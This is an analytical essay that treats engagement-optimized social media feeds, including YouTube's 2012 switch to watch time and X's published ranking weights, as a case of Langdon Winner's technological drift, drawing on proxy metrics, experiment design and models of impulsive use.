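# Engagement-Optimized Recommender Systems as a Case of Technological Drift

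## What technological drift is and how a feed is ranked

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user. Online shops use these systems to suggest products, film services use them to suggest films, and social media platforms use them to choose which posts a person sees and in what order. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, which is how likely the user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching. The older chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

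Critics have blamed engagement ranking for wasted time, angrier politics and unhappier teenagers, though researchers disagree about how much of this the evidence supports. Hardly anyone argues that the engineers who built the first ranked feeds wanted those results, so the feed may be a case of what the political theorist Langdon Winner called technological drift, in which technologies adopted for limited purposes together produce results that nobody intended or controls.

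### Winner's account of drift

Winner (1977) arrived at the term "technological drift" in *Autonomous Technology* while discussing an old debate over whether technical change follows its own laws and forces society to adapt, or whether people choose their tools and therefore the consequences. He thought people made real choices, but that those choices explained much less than defenders of the second view supposed. He used an example from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto to show why.

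In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland, began to replace dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles. A schoolteacher had brought the first one to the district for fishing trips. With snowmobiles, herders could do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact, and the tame reindeer returned to the wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the motorized roundups stampeded pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost cash to buy and run, and many families had to sell their stock and leave herding. A highly egalitarian community quickly became hierarchical. The herders had known what they were buying and why, but Winner describes what followed as a series of "partial adaptations adding up to results that no one 'chose' or 'controlled.'"

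Drift is this pattern on the scale of a whole society. Winner begins with an account he found in many writers of his time, in which people develop each technology under a narrow range of considerations, the technologies interact in ways that no person or institution anticipates, and almost nothing short of disaster regulates the outcome. In the standard picture of American democracy, people who see a threat to their interests organize and bargain. Under drift, they often discover the threat only after the effects have taken hold, when they can do little except ask for compensation.

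Winner accepts only part of that story. He thought the phrase "unintended consequences" was becoming doctrine and excused too much. Nobody could have foreseen some effects, but people could have foreseen and limited many others, such as the rising noise of cities. Winner calls effects of this kind "not not intended", because nothing in the original plan aimed to prevent them. He also argues that industrial societies count on technology to do more than its makers planned, enjoy the extra benefits, and accept the extra harms as part of progress. Drift is therefore partly willed, since people agree in advance not to ask too early where a technology is going.

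Knowledge is also scattered. Winner observed that those who build computing capacity seldom take an interest in all its possible uses, and that those who run a particular application know very little about its social effects. Reformers in the 1970s wanted more research before a technology spread and more public involvement in judging it. Winner doubted that more data would be enough while people's basic ideas of "choice" and "control" remained confused.

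Two other ideas in the book are easily confused with drift. Reverse adaptation occurs when people adjust their ends to fit the technical means available, as when the wish to get around becomes the wish to own a car. The technological imperative is what a technology requires of its surroundings in order to work, as a car requires roads, fuel and repair shops. Drift concerns how the overall result comes about, and either of the other two may be part of that process.

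### Four questions for the case

Winner gives no test for deciding whether something is a case of drift. The four questions below are a reading of his argument, made for the purpose of examining the feed:

1. Was the result intended?
2. Did it come from many local decisions?
3. Did those in charge understand it?
4. Could it be undone once known?

A company may intend one effect of a change and not another. If a platform set out to make people spend longer on the app and they did, that result is a success rather than drift. If the change also made political quarrels worse, that effect may count as drift. Winner's "not not intended" adds a middle case, in which somebody foresaw the effect, or easily could have, and no one had the job of preventing it.

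Drift differs from an ordinary bad decision in how many decisions it involves. An executive who orders a harmful change and gets it has set a policy. Drift requires many people who are each solving a smaller problem, such as an engineer raising a click rate, a publisher rewriting headlines to suit the feed, and a user tapping on what comes up.

Whether a company is drifting depends partly on when it understood the harm it was causing. A company that learns of a harm five years after causing it was drifting during those five years. What it does after that is harder to classify, and much of the argument about social media companies is about what their staff knew and when.

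Undoing a technological change is both a technical and a social problem. A Skolt family could sell its snowmobile, but the reindeer had already gone wild. Similarly, an engineer can change a number in a ranking formula in minutes, but the habits and businesses that grew up around the old number remain.

### How a feed is ranked

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023) draws on company papers and leaked documents to show that the big platforms' ranking systems are more alike than different. The best documented is the "For You" feed of X, formerly Twitter. X (2026) describes each stage in the notes to its published code. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), in Russian, reports that the company added the actual numbers in its formula in August 2026. Outsiders cannot confirm that the live service runs exactly this code, but the design matches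 what Narayanan reconstructed for Facebook.

No platform can score every post each time someone opens the app, so a fast, rough search first selects candidates for the feed. On X, one source supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another looks for posts by strangers. It turns the user's history and each post into long lists of numbers, then multiplies the user's list by the post's list entry by entry and adds up the products. A higher total means a better match. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. A few thousand candidates enter the process on a typical request, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk-through of the August code.

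Next, a machine-learned model estimates the probability that the user will take each of a range of actions on each candidate post. X's notes list fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, expanding a photo, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The newer code has about sixty, according to the walk-through. Narayanan explains that the basic logic is to predict a user's response from how similar users responded to similar posts. These estimates are poor for any one person and post. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them. But across millions of users, the estimates are accurate enough to find both the posts that will spread widely and the small audience for an obscure one.

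The system then has a set of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

ranking score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights. An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights affect the ranking. Suppose post A is a friend's holiday photo and post B is a complaint about the local school. A user has a 0.10 chance of liking A and a 0.01 chance of commenting on it. For B, both chances are 0.04. A like has a weight of 1 throughout.

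| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment weighs 1 | Score if a comment weighs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

The photograph ranks first when likes and comments have equal weight. When a comment has a weight of 15, the complaint leads by a wide margin for the same user and posts. The order flips as soon as a comment counts for more than two likes. The choice between 1 and 15 depends on how much the company values a comment, and in 2018 Facebook decided that a comment was worth many times a like.

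In August 2026, X's weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link to send elsewhere, and −234 for a report to the moderators. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, and does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the score noticeably. If a viewer has a 0.02 chance of liking a post and a 0.00002 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts a little under 0.005. Readers of the code divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added an explanation the next day.

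X ranks posts by score, with some adjustments. To keep one busy account from filling the screen, it multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625, a third by about 0.44, and so on down to a minimum of 0.25. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It may also move one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, to give the post a chance and collect information about it. X selects 50 posts and shows the user 35, using the extras to replace any that the final safety checks remove.

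The next round of training uses the user's responses to those 35. Narayanan calls this record of behaviour the fuel of the engine. Someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years generates a record covering more than half a million videos. The record contains no reactions to posts the user never saw. People also pay more attention to posts near the top, so engineers have to work out how much of a post's success came from its position.

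A feed built this way is a deployed optimizer, a system already in use that keeps adjusting its output to raise a chosen measure. The people around it adjust too. If complaints about the school reach more people than holiday photographs do, some users will post more complaints, and the next day's candidate posts will include more of them. The model, retrained on the new behaviour, will find more people who respond. Narayanan argues that such effects arise from the software and its users together, and that researchers are far from able to trace these feedback loops in full. Engineers have few ways to steer the loops. They can change a weight, but it applies to jokes, health advice and election news alike.

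### Engagement as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they actually want. A platform may want advertising income, users who are still there next year, and perhaps a decent public conversation, but these goals don't help it choose which of two posts to show someone at a given moment. Engagement helps with that choice because the platform gets an observation within seconds of showing each post. Narayanan says this is why engagement is an attractive measure, and adds that developers know its limits.

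The general danger is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once a central bank relied on them for control. In its usual short form, the law says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In a feed this can happen in two ways. First, ranking by predicted comments puts whatever draws comments at the top, including insults and bait. The top posts are therefore a different sample from ordinary posts, where comments may well go along with quality because people reply to things that interest them. Second, people who write posts learn what the ranking rewards and produce it on purpose.

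Platforms prefer signals that need no effort from the user, such as how long a video stays on the screen, because they are plentiful. But these signals often reflect quick reactions rather than what the user values. Narayanan gives the example of a viewer who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu vaccination because the speaker does not look like a stereotypical doctor, then lingers on an angry video and later regrets it. The platform records the first video as dull and the second as interesting. A Stanford-led study of X found a similar problem across the feed as a whole. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarizes the finding as outrage being counted as interest.

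Winner described a related problem in American schools. Pupils spent much of their final years practising for multiple-choice entrance tests, and an official of the testing organization passed on teachers' warning that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests left it out. Goodhart's law applies when scores stop tracking education, while reverse adaptation occurs when teachers and pupils begin to see the score as the purpose of education. The distinction matters for social media because a user who posts for likes, or an editor who judges an article by its shares, has adopted the proxy as a goal rather than merely gaming it.

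The problem Narayanan identifies is with ranking by engagement, not with ranking in general. He points out that newest-first is also an algorithm, and that it also favours those who already have a large following. A platform could rank by something else if it found a measure it trusted more and could observe as often.

### How to read an experiment on a feed

People who see a lot of angry politics in their feeds may be angry because of the feed, or may see it because they were already angry. A simple comparison of heavy and light users cannot separate these explanations, but a randomized experiment can. The experimenter randomly assigns users to two groups, changes the feed for one, and compares the groups' averages afterwards. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, apart from random variation that shrinks as the groups get larger.

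Companies constantly run such trials, called A/B tests, and usually measure behaviour, such as how many people in each group open the app on a given day. Academic researchers more often add a survey on mood or political opinion. These surveys use different scales, so researchers convert the results into standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people differ from one another. For example, if people's ratings of the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 have an SD of 20 points, and the new feed moves the average by 2 points, the effect is 2 divided by 20, or 0.1 SD.

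A shift of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) is small. On a bell-shaped distribution, it would move a person from the middle of the ranking to above 54 per cent of the others. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the changed feed would have the higher score about 53 times in 100. Small shifts can still matter when they affect many people. If 2.3 per cent of a population are beyond a clinical threshold two SD from the average, and everyone moves 0.1 SD in that direction, the share beyond it rises to 2.9 per cent. In a population of ten million, that is about 60,000 more people.

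What an estimate of zero shows also depends on its margin of error. With 500 people in each group, the 95 per cent margin is roughly ±0.12 SD, so an effect of 0.1 SD is still possible. The margin falls to about ±0.03 SD with 10,000 in each group, and an estimate of zero is then good evidence against an effect of that size. An experimenter needs around 1,600 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 SD.

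Even large tests can miss slow effects, because most tests are short. Narayanan cites a Facebook trial in which extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. To catch such reversals, a company can keep a holdout, a group of users who don't get a change for months while everyone else does. It can do this for only a few of the thousands of decisions it makes.

A harder problem is that the comparison works only if one group's treatment does not affect the other. Suppose engagement ranking has led politicians to write nastier posts. A user whom researchers switch to a chronological feed still reads those politicians, as do the user's friends, and television news quotes them. Both groups are exposed to the change, so comparing them does not reveal it. Narayanan considers such harms impossible to measure by experiments on users, even in theory. That is true of experiments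 that randomize individuals, but researchers can sometimes randomize whole communities or compare places that a product reached at different dates. These methods leave far fewer units to compare and produce much wider margins of error.

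## 2006 to 2016: engagement becomes the measure

Amazon was recommending products by the late 1990s, and Netflix was recommending films by 2000. Social media platforms made little use of such methods until the 2010s, and Narayanan suggests that computing costs may have deterred them. The most admired technique of the late 2000s, matrix factorization, uses a table of users' ratings to find hidden qualities, such as how funny a film is, that would explain those ratings. It could handle Netflix's stock of about 18,000 titles but not billions of posts. Netflix at first ranked films by predicting how many stars a customer would give them, whereas social platforms came to predict what people would do in the next few seconds or minutes.

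### Facebook and the overfull feed

Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, twenty days before it opened registration to anyone with an email address. *The Invisible Hand* (Kim, 2024), a student thesis on the feed's history, describes the first version as chronological. By 2009 the service had more than 300 million users. Studies from those years found that the average user had around 250 Facebook friends. Adults typically have about five close ties, so a newest-first list could easily bury posts from the few people a user cared about. Facebook began ranking posts in 2009. Adam Mosseri, a Facebook executive, later wrote that without the News Feed people would face "far too much information for any one person."

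Facebook introduced the like button in February 2009. Users could approve of a post with one click instead of writing a comment, and each click gave the company a record of who had responded to which post.

The early ranking made only modest use of such records. In 2010 Facebook used a formula called EdgeRank, which Narayanan describes as three factors multiplied together: how much the user was thought to care about the person posting, a weight for the type of post, and a factor that shrank as the post aged. If a close friend counts 3 and an acquaintance 1, and a photo counts 2 and plain text 1, then a close friend's photo from five hours ago scores 3 × 2 ÷ 5 = 1.2, and an acquaintance's text from one hour ago scores 1 × 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The photo ranks first, but two hours later its score would be about 0.86, and it would rank below a new hour-old text from an acquaintance. The feed was therefore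 still roughly newest first. Engineers set all the values by hand, including their guess that photos interested people more than text.

Facebook soon replaced EdgeRank with machine learning. Engineers no longer had to guess whether a user preferred photos, because a model could learn this from the user's record. They still had to choose what the model would predict, and they chose the actions the company was already recording.

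Kim argues that profit cannot have been the only motive for ranking because Facebook had already become cash-flow positive in 2009. This argument is weak, since a company that has just begun to cover its costs still wants to earn more. Kim also considers ranking a natural and perhaps inevitable answer to the flood of posts. This is partly right, because users had too many posts to read and something had to be left out, but their shortage of time did not determine what. Facebook could have let users name their closest friends and put them first, or asked people now and then which posts they had been glad to see.

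### YouTube changes from views to minutes

When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in 2011, the company measured success by the number of views, and the team had trained a model to maximize clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) describes how a user looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about it. The user would leave and try another video, and the system would count each click as a success even though the user hadn't found the footage.

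In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time." *Stretch*, his chapter with Susan Wojcicki (YouTube's chief executive from 2014) in John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters*, recounts the argument that followed. Goodrow asked colleagues to imagine someone who searches for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not leave the viewer able to tie one. Engineers from Google Search wanted the first video at the top, but Goodrow wanted the second. He argued that viewers are "by definition" happier watching even two minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute one.

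Goodrow won after six months, and the new ranking went live on 15 March 2012. Views fell by about 20 per cent in a day. Some creators telephoned to say that something must be broken, and one who made misleading videos for a living complained of being unable to pay the mortgage. YouTube explained the change in a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It said that the old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, for example with suggestive thumbnails. Longer viewing, it said, showed that people were happier with what they found, and also created more opportunities for revenue. YouTube compared itself with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day.

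Early reports disagree about how viewing time changed. Business Insider repeats a claim that average viewing per video rose from one minute to four within a year. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* gives 3.39 minutes in January 2012 and 3.95 later that year, a rise of 17 per cent. YouTube said that total viewing time rose immediately, while Softpedia thought it had fallen along with views. YouTube had the logs, whereas Softpedia seems to have inferred the drop in viewing time from the drop in views.

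### How YouTube predicted watch time

By 2016 YouTube was using neural networks to recommend videos. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the design, which has the same two stages as X's feed.

The first stage cuts millions of videos to a few hundred. The engineers treated this as a classification problem with one class per video, according to del Río's (2016) lecture slides on *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. The system predicts which video a user will watch next at a given moment. A network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, u, and every video i has its own list, vᵢ. The probability of video i is proportional to e raised to the power u·vᵢ, where u·vᵢ is the same kind of matching total that X computes. Training adjusts the lists to make the videos people actually watched more probable. When someone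 opens the site, the system only has to find the videos with the largest values of u·vᵢ.

YouTube had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, but the engineers trained this stage on completed views because there was "orders of magnitude more implicit user history available." They knew completed views were a stand-in. A later Knight First Amendment Institute paper quotes YouTube engineers as writing that recommendation "often involves solving a surrogate problem" and applying the result to the real one.

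The second stage ranks the few hundred candidates by expected watch time, the average number of seconds the user would spend on a video if shown it, counting zero if the user doesn't click. The engineers got this from a small change to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times people saw the video and passed it over. Adrian Colyer's 2016 summary explains that YouTube weighted each click by how long the person then watched. A showing without a click still counted as one. If a video is shown N times and gets k clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ, the odds become

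(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) ÷ (N − k)

This is close to the total watch time divided by N, because k is small. For example, if an honest video gets 20 clicks in 1,000 showings and each viewer who clicks watches for 300 seconds, the formula gives 6,000 ÷ 980, or 6.1 seconds per showing, and the true average is 6.0. If a misleading video gets 60 clicks in 1,000 showings but viewers leave after 40 seconds, the formula gives 2,400 ÷ 940, or 2.6 seconds. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first by three to one, while ranking by watch time puts the honest one first by more than two to one.

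The new objective fixed the fault YouTube had found, but it also built in Goodrow's answer about the bow tie. The formula has no term for whether viewers learn to tie one. If both videos are equally likely to be clicked, and people watch two minutes of the joke-filled video and all of the one-minute lesson, the joke-filled video scores twice as high.

### Targets, advertising and small gains

In November 2012 YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, ten times the level at the time. They chose the end of 2016 as the deadline because they thought 2015 was too soon and 2017 "sounded weird". Meeting it required viewing to grow by about 78 per cent a year. Efrati reports the same target in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* and equates it to about 20 per cent of the time people spent watching television.

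Teams across the company had their own percentages to deliver towards the goal, and one of the supporting targets was to increase children's engagement and the hours spent on gaming videos. Goodrow's name appeared beside "one billion hours" at every weekly staff meeting, with a coloured bar for progress. He had told his boss that he would resign if they missed the deadline. Wojcicki calls the goal a religion at YouTube and says she worried that it could do harm if badly managed. According to Fortune (2019), YouTube used such metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including staff pay.

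Advertising also came to favor longer viewing, though not at first. YouTube then showed ads only before a video started, so fewer starts meant less revenue, and Goodrow warned of a significant loss. Over time, longer viewing helped advertising because longer videos leave room for more ads, and longer visits for even more. The Knight paper says that video platforms usually charge advertisers each time a user sees an ad, while Facebook and Twitter more often charge for an action such as a click. This matches the companies' choice to measure minutes on YouTube and interactions on Facebook and Twitter. The paper concludes that feeds serve advertisers first and users second. YouTube's 2012 switch doesn't fit that view easily, since the company gave up revenue to make it. But Goodrow also saw no conflict between users and advertisers, because he expected satisfied viewers to watch more and so bring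 in more advertising.

YouTube met the goal through A/B tests, in which engineers kept a change if it raised watch time. When it extended the new ranking to search later in 2012, YouTube reported that the experiments had "proven positive -- less clicking, more watching." These experiments tested whether ranking by watch time increased watch time, so they could hardly show whether watch time was the right thing to increase. Some companies now use programs called contextual bandits to automate part of this process.

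By 2016 Goodrow's engineers were looking for changes that would increase viewing by as little as 0.2 per cent. They found about 150 that year and needed nearly all of them to reach a billion hours a day, which YouTube passed that autumn. If each change added 0.2 per cent and the gains lasted, together they would have raised viewing by 35 per cent.

Only a very large company can reliably detect gains this small. If daily viewing varies between users by about as much as its average, a test needs some four million people in each group to reliably detect a change of 0.2 per cent. YouTube had more than a billion users and logged every minute they watched, but it had far less data on what they thought of their viewing. Suppose one user in a thousand answers a survey, so that the same test yields 4,000 answers per group. The test can then reliably detect differences in satisfaction only of about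 0.06 standard deviations (SD) or more. If each of 150 changes lowered satisfaction by 0.002 SD, the total loss would be 0.3 SD, but hardly any of the individual tests would detect a drop. These figures are invented, and nothing shows that YouTube's changes had this effect. But a company that selects changes this way would be unlikely to notice such a loss unless it kept a holdout, a group of users who don't receive the changes, for the whole year. Narayanan makes a related point about people who give up an app after six months. The company will have made countless changes in that time and cannot tell which of them was responsible.

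YouTube did sometimes accept a loss of watch time. For example, it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Watch time was down by half a per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above its old level. Goodrow tells this as a story about principle, which it is, but the three-week result was also misleading even by YouTube's own measure. YouTube also made it harder to approve changes that might lower watch time. These needed a careful estimate of the damage and then agreement inside the company, while a change that raised watch time needed only a good test result.

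### Instagram, Twitter and a formula in public

Instagram and Twitter moved to ranked feeds in 2016, and both gave the reason Facebook had given earlier, that users were missing posts. Instagram later said that its users had been missing 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds. Twitter announced its change under the title "Never miss important Tweets from people you follow". Until then, Twitter had shown users the posts and retweets of the accounts they followed in chronological order. It now used a model to select the important tweets by predicting engagement, as Facebook did.

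Outsiders could not see how Twitter weighted engagement until 31 March 2023, when the company published much of its code. Narayanan wrote in a 2023 essay about the release that no major platform had made its engagement formula public before. Twitter published the weights in a separate file because it changed them too often to keep them in the code. In the first version, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author then answered was worth 75, according to CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University. Twitter soon revised the file. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, published by Landian News, lists the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

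By August 2026 the weight of a reply had fallen to 5. If a viewer had a 0.02 chance of liking a post and a 0.005 chance of replying to it, the possible reply supplied 93 per cent of the combined score from those two actions under the first weights, 87 per cent under the second, and 71 per cent in 2026. A post written to start an argument had lost some of its advantage over one that people merely like, but kept much of it.

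The code Twitter released left out the trained models and the data, so outsiders could not run it to see why a particular post reached a particular person. It showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by between two and four. Narayanan cautions that their audience may not have grown by the same factor, since reach also depends on how people respond as posts spread. Only Twitter could know how much the multiplier increased their reach, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

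On 20 January 2026, X published a rebuilt recommender system based on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind AI chatbots. Elon Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land. Researchers told Engadget that the release did little to explain how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). Antipov reported that X did not release the working weights until 13 August.

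The 2026 formula contained two notable changes. The first adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second a viewer is predicted to spend on it. In 2023, Narayanan had been pleased that Twitter did not seem to count how long people paused on a tweet, because people pause on things they would never choose to share. If the prediction enters as plain seconds, three seconds add 0.012, slightly more than a 2% chance of a like adds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that the model may rescale its predictions first, so this comparison is rough. The second change raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, which favours conversation among acquaintances.

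X has continued to adjust its weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary from around the start of December 2026, Mick reports that the weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and calls this a heavier penalty. Measured in likes, however, the penalty fell from about 86 likes to 79, because the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months. Mick also found that X now labels posts that fish for replies and, by X's own description, gives them no credit for the replies they are predicted to draw. X built this defence against behaviour that its own formula encouraged, though it may not be active yet, because the last switch for it is not in the public code.

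### What people objected to at the time

The watch-time decision met resistance inside Google. The search engineers thought it would waste people's time. Others pointed to the loss of views, which creators cared about, and of revenue. In Wojcicki and Goodrow's account, nobody asks which kinds of video hold people longest, or what creators would make once they knew that minutes counted. Both had supported the change and gave their account several years later, so they may have left out other doubts. In its public posts from 2012, YouTube treated the question only as a matter of tactics. It noted that some creators were already shortening their videos and others lengthening them to suit the new ranking, and advised both to stop.

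YouTube had good reason to expect such behaviour. Its earlier use of clicks as the target had encouraged misleading thumbnails, a problem that took about a year to discover and correct. It then chose a better proxy and pursued it far more forcefully for four years. In Winner's terms, the side effects were "not not intended", because people could have looked for them but nobody was responsible for doing so.

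Narayanan's partial explanation is that platform engineers want the system to be neutral between kinds of content and trust the data to reveal what users want. An engineer who thinks this way doesn't need an opinion about which videos should do well, and has little reason to ask what people are watching during a billion hours of viewing.

In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow (2017) celebrated the billion hours as "the enjoyment of the fantastically diverse videos" on the site and wrote of people "rewarding their curiosity" every day. Wojcicki was less sure by the time of the book. She wrote that two videos watched for ten minutes each add the same amount to watch time, "but which one makes you happier?"

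## From 2012: more time on the feed, and whether users valued it

YouTube adopted watch time in 2012 on the assumption that people give more time to what they value more. This assumption rests on what economists call revealed preference, the principle that what people choose, when they could have chosen otherwise, is better evidence of what they want than what they say. If the principle holds for feeds, a ranking that keeps people watching longer makes them better off, and the answer to Wojcicki's question about which video makes you happier is the one you watch longer.

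There are good reasons to treat time on the feed as evidence that users value it. More than five billion people use social media, for an average of over two hours a day, when they could watch television or go to bed instead. People often say in surveys that they would like to spend less time on their phones, but they can say so without giving anything up. An engineer who overrides users' choices needs some other measure of what they value, and may well substitute a personal opinion of how they should spend their time. People also put a high price on access when researchers ask them to. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, beyond anything they pay for it.

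This defence makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people who keep using a platform get more from it than they give up. The second is that when a change in the ranking makes people stay longer, the added time is worth having. Engagement ranking depends on the second claim, because a company's tests detect added time. Someone may get a lot out of an hour on YouTube but nothing out of the ten minutes that a new ranking adds.

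### The impulsive self and the reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a feed whose users sometimes keep consuming content when they would rather stop. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right that the guest wanted more.

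In the model, a user looks at one item after another. The user's reflective self gets an average value v from each item as long as it is interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. Each item also appeals to the user's impulsive self with probability p, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item before the reflective self can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

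A visit therefore has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average and gains v − W on each. After that it wants to leave, but the user carries on for as long as the impulsive self keeps getting caught, which is p ÷ (1 − p) further items on average, and each of these costs W. Adding the parts gives

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

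The table uses invented numbers, with W = 1 and v = 1.5 throughout.

| Content | Items the user wanted | Items the user did not want | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.923, p = 0) | 13 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| More moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.75) | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| More moreish still (q = 0.9, p = 0.833) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

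If session length rises from 10 to 13, a company that records nothing else cannot tell whether its content has become more interesting or more moreish. The user's benefit rises by 30 per cent in the first case and falls by 60 per cent in the second.

In the last row the user gets no benefit from the visit, yet each increase in moreishness up to that point lengthened sessions and so would have passed an A/B test on session length. If moreishness rises any further, the reflective self, which knows how its visits tend to go, stops visiting, and session length drops from 15 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest exactly where the benefit reaches zero. They think this may explain why heavy users sometimes quit "cold turkey".

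Moreish content is not always bad for the user, since a video that is hard to stop watching may also be a better video. Suppose v rises by 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, seeing 11 items and gaining a benefit of 6. But sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.9, where the user sees between 18 and 19 items and again gains nothing.

The platform in this model has no advertisers, and its only goal is to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it assumes that what users do is what they want. A charity's browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed by the user's past activity would go wrong in the same way. People in the model can end up overusing the platform without anyone wanting them to, which matters to whether the feed is a case of drift.

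### Retraining a feed

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that users train the feed. Someone who is tired of a kind of content can stop tapping on it, and the next day's recommendations will change. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much patience this takes.

The feed in Shirali's model has two kinds of item to offer. One is tempting and holds everybody longer. The other is worth more to this particular user. The reflective self decides whether to open an item, the impulsive self decides how long to stay, and the feed recommends whatever it expects to hold the user longest. To teach it, the user has to skip tempting items and lose the smaller enjoyment they would have given. If most other users really do prefer the tempting kind, so that the feed offers it by default, skipping pays only for a user who looks ahead by more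 than

b ÷ (b − a)

recommendations, where b is the value of the better item and a the value of the tempting one. With b = 10 and a = 5, the user has to look 2 recommendations ahead. With a = 8 it is 5, and with a = 9.5 it is 20. Anyone less patient opens the tempting items, and the feed goes on serving them. Retraining is therefore hardest when the two kinds are nearly as good as each other, a difference that a user might hardly notice in any single item.

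This is easier if users have a button that takes little effort to press and only signals disinterest, like X's "not interested" option, because they can send the signal without giving up the feed. If b = 10, a = 8, tempting items hold people twice as long, and the effort of pressing the button is set at 1, the required foresight falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. However, Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm interprets their strategy perfectly, so the burden is probably heavier than the model implies.

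Both papers are theoretical and use no data from users. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat what a person wants on reflection as their real preference, which is disputable. Someone who meant to read a book but laughed at videos for an hour may have had the better evening. Their model also doesn't contradict the claim about totals, because a user who sees that visits aren't worth it will stay away. That conclusion assumes that people can foresee their own behaviour and that other people's use of the platform doesn't make life off it worse.

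### Paying people to stay away

The most direct way to test a platform's overall effect on its users is to take it away from some of them at random. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which one group deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online overall, so they had not simply switched to other sites, and they spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news. Their wellbeing rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). A later trial of five weeks off Facebook or Instagram found a gain of about 0.05 SD.

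After the break, people went on using Facebook much less and put a lower price on it, which is harder to reconcile with revealed preference. If their earlier use had reflected a settled judgement of what Facebook was worth to them, a month away should not have changed the price. They may have found that they missed it less than they expected. Or they may have lost a habit, in which case Facebook really was worth less to them by then, and the earlier price was not a mistake.

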